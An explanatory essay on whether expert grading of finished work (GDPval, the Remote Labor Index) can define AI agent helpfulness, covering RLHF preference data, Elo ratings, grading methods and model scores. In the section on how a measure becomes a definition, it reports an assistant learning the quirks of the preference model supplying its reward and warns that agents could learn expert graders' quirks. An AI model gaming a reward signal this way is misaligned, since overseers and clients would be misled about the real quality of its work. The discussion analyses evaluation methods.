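# Expert-graded work deliverables as a definition of AI agent helpfulness

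## From rating replies to grading finished work

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task on its own. It chooses each step, such as opening a file, running code or searching the web, until it stops. Since 2025 researchers have tested agents with assignments from real paid work. The agent receives each assignment as a brief, which consists of written instructions and input files. It returns a deliverable, which is one or more finished files, such as a report, a spreadsheet or an engineering blueprint. Experts then judge the deliverable, usually against a reference deliverable that a human professional produced from the same brief. This is called whole-deliverable grading because the experts judge the finished work rather than the individual replies and steps that led to it.

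Grading whole deliverables began as a way to find out what agents can do. It also suggests a definition of helpfulness that differs from the one developers used when AI systems mostly chatted.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed calling an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless in their 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Honesty meant giving accurate information, with stated confidence that matches how often the system is right. Harmlessness included refusing to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

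Askell and colleagues expected a helpful system to make a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as it could, and to ask follow-up questions when it lacked information. Ideally, it would also redirect requests that rest on a mistake. For example, someone who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a notation very close to the machine's own instructions, might be better off with a different approach. An appendix described helpfulness more broadly, saying that a helpful assistant "will always try to do what is in the humans' best interests".

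These descriptions can conflict in practice, because a system can work hard on a request exactly as written and still serve the user badly if the request was a poor one. The paper left open whether people's preferences, their idealised preferences or their wellbeing should count. It acknowledged that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are all at least somewhat subjective, and it made whoever deploys a system responsible for how they define alignment. If failing to act in someone's interest counts as harming them, helpfulness and harmlessness become the same requirement. The paper kept them separate mainly because people can fairly easily tell active harm from a withheld benefit.

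### Turn-level preference and the Elo rating

Training needs a number for each reply, which a paragraph about best interests doesn't provide. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) got that number from people's choices. Crowdworkers, people who take small paid jobs online, asked a model for help with anything that text can handle. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Each choice is called a turn-level preference, and a typical conversation produced about four. Across three rounds of collection, the team gathered roughly 118,000 preferences on helpfulness. They discarded the faintest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so the data held no ties.

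The team used the workers' choices to train a preference model, a second language model that scores replies so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply a worker would pick. The team then trained the assistant with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The reward was the preference model's score, so the assistant was in effect trained to write replies that workers would choose.

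The other job was to rank models. Workers chatted with two models at once, one reply from each at every turn, and the team turned the resulting win rates into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If model A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and model B has rating R<sub>B</sub>, the share of comparisons that A should win is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose workers prefer model A to model B in 64 out of 100 comparisons. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of 1.78 by 400 gives 100, so A is rated 100 points above B. If B is rated 100 points above a third model, C, then A leads C by 200 points, and the formula predicts that A wins 76% of the time, even if no worker has compared them directly. Adding the point gaps is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so a few thousand choices scattered across different pairs can rank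 a dozen models.

The preference model's score converts to a win rate by the same curve as Elo, but with base e instead of 10, so a one-point difference in score equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues remark that win rates, Elo ratings and preference scores are conceptually interchangeable. The assistant's makers therefore train it on the same quantity they use to rank it, in different units.

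An Elo rating has no fixed zero point, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A buyer can learn from the ratings which of two models people prefer, but not whether either is good enough to use.

Ratings also depend heavily on what raters can notice. When Anthropic's researchers labelled a sample of about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, where chance would give 50%. The team told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with dead web links. The preference model had a similar weakness. In one test pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent but wrong explanation, claiming for example that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes (the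 real figure is 270). The preference model strongly favoured the fluent reply. The example is a little unfair, because researchers wrote it by hand and the preference model had trained only on text from models, but the error is consistent with the workers' preference for replies with dead links.

### When few turns remain to rate

Rating replies suits a conversation in which each turn is short enough to read and the person steers as they go. Agents now work very differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model of November 2026, describes a system that works on ambiguous problems for days and can coordinate hundreds of subagents, which each handle part of the job. The user writes a brief, and the next thing they read may well be the deliverable. In between, the agent runs commands, searches for information and discards drafts, none of which it addresses to anyone.

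Raters could in principle compare those intermediate steps in pairs, as crowdworkers once compared replies, but the value of a step depends on what happens later. A wrong figure entered in a spreadsheet in the first hour may ruin the result, or do no damage if the agent catches it later. A rater who sees only that step can't tell whether the agent caught the error.

The rater's role also changes. In 2022, a crowdworker asked the question, judged the answers, and decided where the conversation went next by choosing between them. Nobody makes those choices during a long autonomous job, so the agent either finds its own mistakes or builds on them. Judging the finished work also requires someone who knows the field, because a person who can say which of two chat replies reads better may not know whether a set of audit papers is sound.

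Grading finished work also yields less information for the effort. Four choices between replies in one short conversation show roughly where a model went right or wrong. A task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, takes an expert seven hours on average, and a grader then compares one finished piece of work with another. A verdict of "worse" alone doesn't show which of the many decisions in the work was to blame. But the grader is judging what a client would actually use.

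### The candidate definition

Written out as a definition, the practice comes to this: *an agent is helpful to the degree that experts in the occupation judge its finished work at least as good as a competent professional's.*

"To the degree" makes helpfulness a rate. Over many briefs, an agent whose work passes 40 times in 100 is twice as helpful as one whose work passes 20 times. "At least as good" counts ties in the agent's favour. The professional's work provides a fixed point of comparison. Elo ratings lack one, so a model can top every ranking of models and still lose to a person nearly every time. Models were compared with human writers before agents. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write an assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading that result as a guide to real-world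 tasks, and their comparison still relied on crowdworkers judging replies rather than experts grading finished work.

Expert graders should help catch errors like dead links and wrong totals, because an accountant can open the spreadsheet and recompute a total. But the expert is usually not the person who wanted the work done. The definition also doesn't give credit for asking follow-up questions or redirecting requests, both of which were part of the 2021 account, so an agent can pass by flawlessly carrying out a misguided brief.

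Any such grade is a stand-in for outcome value, which is what the client gains or loses from using the deliverable, after the costs of checking, repair and undetected errors. Every expert may rate a sales forecast as equal to an analyst's, and it may still lose the client money because they all missed one wrong growth rate.

### How a measure becomes a definition

The papers introducing these tests present them as measures of capability or automation, not as definitions of helpfulness. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes its test as a direct measurement of model capabilities that can show economic relevance before businesses adopt the technology at scale. It lists among its limits that the brief supplies the full context and that the agent gets one attempt with no conversation. OpenAI's post introducing the test, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world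 tasks* (2025), adds that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. The Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, calls its headline figure the automation rate.

Capability and automation are reasonable things to measure, but they can overstate or understate how much an agent helps. An agent may be capable of excellent work that the client had no use for. It may also save a designer two days on a project that it could never have finished alone, which counts as a failure when calculating an automation rate.

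The tests start to work as a definition of helpfulness when a developer reports the scores as proof that a product is useful, or trains a model to improve them. Developers now commonly report scores this way. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new versions of the company's two most capable models. The launch included a comparison table, and one or other of the new models led on 13 of its 15 lines, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). One line is the Remote Labor Index. The product page lists Fable 5.2's score there as 41.3%, against 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, under the heading "Knowledge work". Anthropic does not label the score a measure of helpfulness, but the same page lists the model's prices and the jobs it is for, so the score is plainly meant as a reason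 to buy.

For most everyday coding and knowledge work, Anthropic recommends that customers start with Claude Opus 5.5, even though it scored 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about half of Fable's result. Opus costs half as much per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. It is also slightly ahead on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in the table, with an Elo rating of 1,800 to Fable's 1,785. By the formula above (assuming the usual 400-point scale), the two are nearly level, with Opus winning about 52% of comparisons. Price evidently affects which model a customer should pick, but the candidate definition leaves it out.

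Other launches have also appealed to professional standards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the model met or exceeded human experts on GDPval 70.9% of the time, and grouped the result with tests of interest to business customers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* included a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards", a marketing claim close to the candidate definition.

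Training models towards the tests has a shorter public record. In the post introducing GDPval, OpenAI said that it had trained an experimental internal version of GPT-5 further to see whether it could do better on the test, and that it did. The post does not describe the training method.

Turn-level preference went through the same change a few years earlier. Bai and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what helpful means, and they let crowdworkers interpret the word as they saw fit. Once the crowdworkers' choices became the reward, their interpretation became the working definition. The same paper shows how this can go wrong. The team trained separate preference models on two halves of its preference data, then trained an assistant against one and used the other as a check. The two models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After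 that, the model supplying the reward scored the assistant higher than the other did, which suggests that the assistant had begun to learn that model's quirks. Experts who grade finished files also have quirks, and an agent trained long enough on their verdicts could learn them.

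## At least as good as a professional's work

The candidate definition compares an agent's work with a competent professional's, so its meaning depends on who that professional is and who makes the comparison. GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, specifies both in detail. The paper describing it appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), which OpenAI used to decide whose work to test.

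### Choosing 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, health care, finance and government. Within each sector they ranked occupations by total wages and took the top five that people do mainly on a computer. Retail trade has only four on the list, so the total is 44 occupations rather than 45.

The team decided what counts as computer work using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled every task as digital or manual. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Lawyers and software developers scored 100%. Counter and rental clerks narrowly qualified at 64%, because GPT-4o labelled some of their tasks, such as answering the telephone, as digital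 and others, such as greeting customers, as manual.

Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, including $477 billion for general and operations managers and $1.8 billion for concierges. Each occupation has the same number of tasks in the test, so a concierge's manual counts as much towards the overall score as an operations manager's plan. Because the score is an average over kinds of work, it doesn't measure the share of the economy's work that an agent can do.

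Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing work this way. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models, so a test should concentrate on the fields where those models matter most. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. That is a reasonable way to track the most advanced models, but it suits a definition of helpfulness less well, because a cheap agent that writes a good lease summary or staff rota is also helpful to the people who need one.

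### Who the professionals are

Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. About one in ten applicants was selected, and those selected had 14 years of experience on average. OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour, and their pay did not depend on how well the models performed.

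GDPval's experts are probably better than the "competent professional" in the candidate definition. Someone who needs half a day's bookkeeping rarely hires a manager with 14 years of experience. An agent could lose to them most of the time and still be better than the person a client would actually have hired, or than having no one do the work.

The experts also had an advantage over the models because, according to OpenAI, the person who wrote each task also produced the deliverable that graders compare with the model's. Task writers know what they meant by an ambiguous phrase, which the model has to infer from the brief and the files. Reviewers worked to remove such ambiguity, but some advantage probably remains.

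### Writing and checking the briefs

The experts based the tasks on work from their own careers. Some deliverables are real work products, and the experts created others to resemble them. Before contributing, every writer completed a practice task and revised it with feedback from an experienced reviewer.

OpenAI's models then screened each submission for problems, such as a missing file or a task that looked like five minutes' work. The experts could overrule them. After that, the task went through at least three human reviews:

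1. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements.
2. A reviewer from the occupation checked that it represented the job, and that a colleague could complete it from the material provided.
3. A third reviewer sent comments back to the writer until the task met the standard.

The average task had five reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Five from each occupation make up the "gold subset" of 220, whose briefs OpenAI has published. The paper's results come from this subset. Its median task takes a professional five hours and is worth about $175 at typical wages, but the range runs from half an hour to 100 hours. (The paper gives two different averages for the subset, 404 minutes in one place and about nine and a half hours in another.)

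Graders considered 89% of the published briefs well specified, meaning about as clear as the instructions they would expect at work. But the test leaves out anything that needs personal data, proprietary software, conversation with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. A stranger could do the remaining work from a folder of files. Even within the chosen occupations, the gold subset covers only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks the team counted.

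### One brief, step by step

One task that Patwardhan and colleagues displayed at ICLR is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club's secondary membership, the "hale club", lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge team handles the reservations, and the task is to write a standard operating procedure that sets out each step of making a booking.

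The brief comes with two Word documents, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots of the booking software. The agent has to produce a PDF manual that includes every step, shows the relevant screens and names the tools involved. The manual should look professionally branded and work both in print and on a screen. According to the brief, the whole team will use it as the official reference so that everyone enters reservations accurately and consistently.

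An agent has to read both files, work out which screenshot belongs to which step, lay out the pages and export them. It can go wrong at any stage, for example by dropping a step, putting a screenshot under the wrong instruction or shrinking the images until nobody can read them on paper.

A grader then opens the brief, the two Word documents and two unlabelled PDF manuals, one from the agent and one from the concierge who wrote the task. They can check the steps against the list and judge whether a new colleague could follow the layout. They may notice that one manual warns about a common mistake and the other doesn't. But they can't try the procedure out without access to the club's booking system. If the list of steps was out of date, both manuals may contain the same error, and the grader won't mark either one down for it.

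### The blind comparison

For the first round of results, the team ran each model three times on every task, and three experts from the relevant occupation graded each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model required roughly a working year of expert time.

Graders ranked the deliverables, recorded whether the AI's work was better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and explained their choice in writing. They could consider structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the AI's work better than or as good as the human's.

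The team removed model names from the files but left the content alone, so graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognized AI work could have marked it up or down based on their opinion of AI writing. The paper does not estimate this effect.

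### Where parity lies

It is tempting to treat a win-or-tie rate of 50% as parity, and Patwardhan and colleagues draw their "parity line" there. But because ties count in the agent's favour, two equally good workers would each score above 50% against the other. Suppose graders call a share *t* of comparisons ties. If the two sides are equally good, each wins half of the rest, so

$$P(\text{win or tie}) = \frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

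When 20% of comparisons are ties, an agent equal to the professional wins 40% and loses 40%, so its combined rate of wins and ties is 60%. An agent with a combined rate of 50% wins only 30% and loses 50%, even though it sits on the parity line. That score may satisfy someone who only needs work no worse than a professional's, but it supports a weaker claim than that the agent and the professional are equally good.

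Agents with the same average rate can also succeed in very different patterns. An agent with a rate of 50% might match the professional every time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, or it might have an even chance on every task. In the first case, a client who knows which tasks are which can rely on the agent for half of the work, but in the second the client has to check everything. The real results lie between these extremes. The best models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale work and did worse in some other sectors, and they scored higher on tasks that take a person under two hours than on longer ones.

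### The scores so far

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in September 2025. Human experts, grading blind, judged 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. In the paper's cost analysis, the win rate of OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. Scores also depend on a model's settings. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its result by up to 6.1 percentage points.

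The ICLR 2026 version of the paper still gives 47.6% as the top result, but on the accompanying poster Patwardhan and colleagues report newer results, with several models above 50% and the best at roughly 74%. They say they used blind comparison by experts for the gold subset, but the text doesn't identify the top model or who graded the newer results.

OpenAI has continued to report scores in its product launches. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑5.4* later reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. In April 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where OpenAI presents the GPT-5.5 score, it describes the tasks but not the graders. This omission matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader, which the GDPval paper does not consider a full substitute for human experts. The comparison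 also comes from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and Google.

Taken at face value, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is well above parity. It lost about 15% of its comparisons, so by the formula above, it would only equal the professionals if graders had called about 70% of all comparisons ties.

OpenAI's launch announcements then moved away from comparing models with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, reports Elo ratings from the second version of GDPval-AA, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, instead of a win-or-tie rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the firm gives models a command line and a web browser, sets them the 220 public GDPval tasks and derives the ratings from blind pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, was rated 1,748, close behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and far ahead of GPT-5.5 at 1,494.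 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the next generation in September, has no GDPval line in its results tables.

OpenAI was still using the test in December 2026, when its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examined which business departments turn to the company's most advanced models. Departments whose kind of work saw larger GDPval gains with GPT-5.6 tended to increase their use of such models faster, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments. This is weak evidence that GDPval scores track usefulness. We would expect a correlation near zero if GDPval measured something unrelated to what businesses want, but 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between departments, and with 19 data points a correlation that large could easily arise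 by chance. How much people use a model is also only a rough guide to what they gain from it.

### What a relative standard can measure

GDPval grades an agent's work by comparing it with a professional's work rather than with a fixed standard. This makes sense partly because most of these tasks have no answer key, and an expert may find it much easier to say which of two nursing care plans is better than to give one of them 7 out of 10. The professional's work also reflects expectations that nobody wrote into the brief, such as how a lawyer normally sets out a contract. And poor source files limit both the professional and the agent, so the agent doesn't have to meet a standard that no person could have met.

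Patwardhan and colleagues say another advantage is that the method has no "upper limit". Once models surpass the human baseline, testers can replace it with a stronger model's work. But the win-or-tie rate against a fixed set of human deliverables can't exceed 100%, and it becomes less informative well before that. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by only 1.9 points on that measure. GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by 254 points on GDPval-AA, which by the usual Elo formula means it should win about 81% of their direct comparisons. Models evidently still had plenty of room to improve at this kind of work when their scores against humans were nearing the limit.

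Changing the opponent can also change the apparent size of the gap between two models. Against professionals, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Converting those rates into odds, with ties counted as wins, gives GPT-5.5 a lead of about 175 Elo points, enough to win about 73% of comparisons between the two. On GDPval-AA the lead is 531 points, enough to win about 96%. The tests differ in set-up and may differ in graders, so the two leads aren't strictly comparable. But we would expect such a mismatch if both models' work is often good enough to beat the same human deliverable and graders can still easily tell which model's work is better.

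Replacing the human baseline would also remove the comparison with a professional from the candidate definition, and a client would again learn only how models compare with each other.

The standard is also only as high as the reference deliverable. Each brief has a single reference, made by one person who may have worked below their usual level. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis did not allow for the possibility that the human's work was unsatisfactory. Suppose an accountant's reference spreadsheet leaves out a tax the client owes. An agent that makes the same mistake but formats the sheet more neatly may well win. An agent that includes the tax should also win, and the results would record both wins in the same way.

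The standard of professional work also changes. The original reference deliverables date from 2025 or earlier, and an accountant who now drafts with an AI agent and corrects the result may do better work than the one who wrote the reference. An agent could keep scoring 85% against the old deliverables while falling behind what a client can buy today.

### How bad the losses were

A verdict of "worse" covers everything from a slightly dull report to advice that could injure someone. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts in the same occupations, who rated how serious each failure was. The last column of this table converts those ratings into numbers per 100 GPT-5 deliverables, assuming that GPT-5 lost 61 of every 100 comparisons. This is the remainder from its 39.0% win rate, if that rate includes ties.

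| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings | Per 100 deliverables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud | about 3% | about 2 |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not dangerous or offensive | about 26% | about 16 |
| Acceptable but weaker | Usable, though the human's work was stronger | about 48% | about 29 |
| Better than the human's | The new expert disagreed with the original verdict | about 23% | about 14 |

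The most common rating was "acceptable but weaker", so many of GPT-5's losses were work a client could have used, such as a report with less helpful detail than the professional's. The 39% win-or-tie rate considerably understates GPT-5's usefulness to someone who needs an adequate report by the afternoon.

About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", which comes to roughly 18 deliverables in every 100. The win-or-tie rate counts these the same as merely dull ones. If two agents each lose 40 comparisons in 100, one because its slides are plain and the other because it occasionally gives a patient the wrong dose, they get the same score and are equally helpful by the candidate definition.

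The 23% of ratings in which the new expert preferred GPT-5's work are harder to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this is roughly how often their graders disagreed in general. Adding those 14 deliverables to GPT-5's score would be wrong, because the team only asked for second opinions on its losses. Second opinions on its wins would presumably have turned some of them into losses.

The wins and ties also were not rated for severity, so nobody checked whether they were fit for use. If both deliverables were unusable but GPT-5's was slightly better than the professional's, it counted as a win for GPT-5. The figure of 18 unfit deliverables in 100 excludes any such cases, so the true number may be higher.

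The ratings cover only GPT-5, and there is no safe way to extend them to later models. If GPT-5.5's losses were bad or catastrophic in the same proportions as GPT-5's, about 4 in 100 of its deliverables would be bad or catastrophic, and about 1 in 220 would be catastrophic. But a better model might have eliminated the clumsy failures and kept the dangerous ones, or the reverse, with the same win-or-tie rate. To find out, someone would have to check whether a client could use each deliverable, including the winners.

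## Acceptable to a reasonable client

A client who has paid for a floor plan mostly wants to know whether it is good enough, and can decide that without seeing another one. Acceptance is therefore a threshold, whereas parity, the standard in GDPval, is a comparison with another piece of work.

Suppose for simplicity that quality is a single number. Call the quality of the agent's deliverable *q*, that of the reference deliverable *r*, and the lowest quality the client would take *c*. Then

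$$\text{acceptance: } q \ge c \qquad\qquad \text{parity: } q \ge r$$

The two tests can give different results. An agent's work can be acceptable but weaker than the professional's, as in many of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, or it can match professional work that was itself unfit for use.

### 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses both ideas. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, released it in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers supplied the brief, the input files and the finished deliverable, and reported how long the job had taken and what it had cost. The team added a few dozen projects from other sources, then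 filtered the collection down to 240 projects.

A project took the professional 28.9 hours on average. The median was only 11.5 hours, since a few very long jobs (up to 450 hours) raise the average. The average price was about $633 and the median was $200. Clients wanted, for example, five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds, a browser game in which falling objects merge, and furniture layouts and a redesigned bathroom for an apartment.

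The researchers left out work that requires physical labour, a team or conversation with the client. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and files that their web-based viewer couldn't display. The agents' instructions included the sentence "Do not ask any questions."

### How evaluators decide

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the input files and studies the professional's deliverable. They then open the AI's deliverable, compare the two and choose one of three ratings, with a written reason:

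1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI's work meets the standard for 2 and is better overall than the professional's.

The majority verdict of three evaluators decides each project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent gets a 2 or a 3.

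An acceptable deliverable that is weaker than the professional's fits neither the first rating nor the second. Evaluators could pass it for being acceptable or fail it for being weaker, and the results probably include some of both, because Mazeika and colleagues treat "at least as good" and "acceptable" as one test. "At least as good" is the stricter requirement here. The team kept only projects where the professional's deliverable was acceptable, so work that is as good should be acceptable too.

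The training materials soften this a little with a "zone of acceptable error". If the professional's deliverable has a minor flaw or lacks something non-critical, evaluators shouldn't penalise the AI for a similar lapse.

Evaluators had a suggested limit of 20 minutes but took 11.4 on average, and they could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Eleven minutes is enough to notice that a video runs for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but it may not be enough to check the dimensions on a full set of building plans. Mazeika and colleagues expect judgements to take longer as agents improve and their errors become less obvious.

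The team also checked for mistakes in both directions by reviewing every verdict in an AI's favour and having two researchers regrade a random AI deliverable from each of 50 projects. The two researchers found no work that evaluators had wrongly failed. But with a sample of 50, the rate of such mistakes could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, so an agent with a measured automation rate of 2.5% could have a true rate of about 8%.

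### An imagined client

Mazeika and colleagues describe the evaluators as trained workers and subject experts, none of whom is the client who paid for the project. They are asked to imagine a reasonable client so that the verdict doesn't depend on one evaluator's taste, much as a court asks what a reasonable person would have done.

The real client knew things that an evaluator has to guess, such as whether the animation was for a television campaign or a trade fair stall. The client could also have asked for changes. A freelancer might have fixed a wrong detail in ten minutes after such a request, but an agent that gets the same detail wrong fails the project.

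Whether a client would accept a deliverable also depends on its price. The first agents' deliverables cost an average of $2.34 to generate. A client who would refuse a mediocre logo at $200 might take it at $2.34, but evaluators have to decide whether the client would accept it "as the commissioned work". The index has a separate cost measure, autoflation, which calculates how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if the client uses the cheapest successful version of each. Autoflation relies on the same verdicts, so it gives no credit for work that is worse but good value.

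The freelancers also chose which past work to offer. Few would offer their worst work, so the reference deliverables are probably better than the average work that clients accept.

### The first results

Manus, an agent from the company Butterfly Effect, had the highest automation rate in October 2025, at 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs.

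The team sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of failure. Of the AI deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, with faults such as child-like drawings made of basic shapes and robotic voice-overs. Incomplete work, with missing parts or videos that stopped early, made up 35.7%. Files were corrupted, empty or unusable in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next. The figures add up to more than 100% because one deliverable could have several faults.

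Agents succeeded mainly in audio, image, writing and data work. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and produced advertisements, reports and interactive charts that evaluators judged at least as good as the professional's.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The rate rose slowly, then quickly. The early figures below come from Mazeika and colleagues and from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the November ones. The last column shows each rate as a number of projects.

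| Model or agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
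| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some accounts give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), that rate covers only the 218 projects tested before US export controls interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from giving agents more time, money and tools. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on a project, and the team's own computer-use system stopped after an hour by default. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The spending limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which is not far below the median project's cost of $200 when a person did it.

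The July set-up also added a second agent as a critic. The critic opened the files and checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results. Scale Labs' leaderboard doesn't include any older model rerun with all these resources, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models themselves.

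A threshold can also make progress look more sudden than it was. In one project, the agent has to make a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of an emerald-cut one, as a 3D model and as realistic renders in two colours of gold. The Center for AI Safety considered Fable 5's ring much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone had a crude rounded shape, and the work was not professional enough to accept. The automation rate counts such a ring as zero, the same as an empty file. If many of an agent's deliverables are just short of acceptable, a modest improvement can make many of them pass at once. The jump from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of Fable may partly reflect this.

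The index also has an Elo rating to track progress below the threshold. Evaluators compare two agents' deliverables and decide which is closer to acceptable. The human professionals' rating is set at 1,000, which gives the scale a fixed reference point that Elo ratings usually lack. The first agents' ratings ranged from 411 to 509.

### Who graded the November work

Anthropic lists the November scores on its product page but doesn't name the graders there. It says Fable 5.2 was set to "high effort" and refers readers to the model's system card, a technical report, for the methods.

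Scale Labs' evaluators seem the most likely graders, though Anthropic doesn't confirm it on the page. All four scores match a whole number of passes out of 240, so the agents probably attempted the complete set of projects. The index's makers keep 230 of those projects private, so Anthropic would have needed their cooperation. The Center for AI Safety also names Scale Labs as the partner that runs the index's manual evaluations, and gives developers an address to write to if they want a model tested. Who did the grading matters because an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried out in July more than doubled the scores of the two newest models it graded.

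### Why GDPval scores were so much higher

In autumn 2025, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat professionals 47.6% of the time, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, scored 2.5%. The gap was just as wide for GPT-5, which was tested on both.

| | GDPval's published tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
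| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, plans and other office documents | Design, video, 3D models, audio, architecture, some data work |
| Graders' question | Is one deliverable better, or are they equally good? | Does the AI's work satisfy the brief as well, and would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Graders | Experts from the occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Do graders know which work is the AI's? | They aren't told | Yes |
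| Average time per judgement | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| GPT-5's score | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The extra requirement of acceptance can't explain much of the gap between GPT-5's scores of 39.0% and 1.7%. To explain all of it, the requirement would have to disqualify about 96% of the GDPval deliverables that graders had judged at least as good as the professional's. But experts considered only about 29% of the losing deliverables unfit for use, and it would be very strange if the others were worse.

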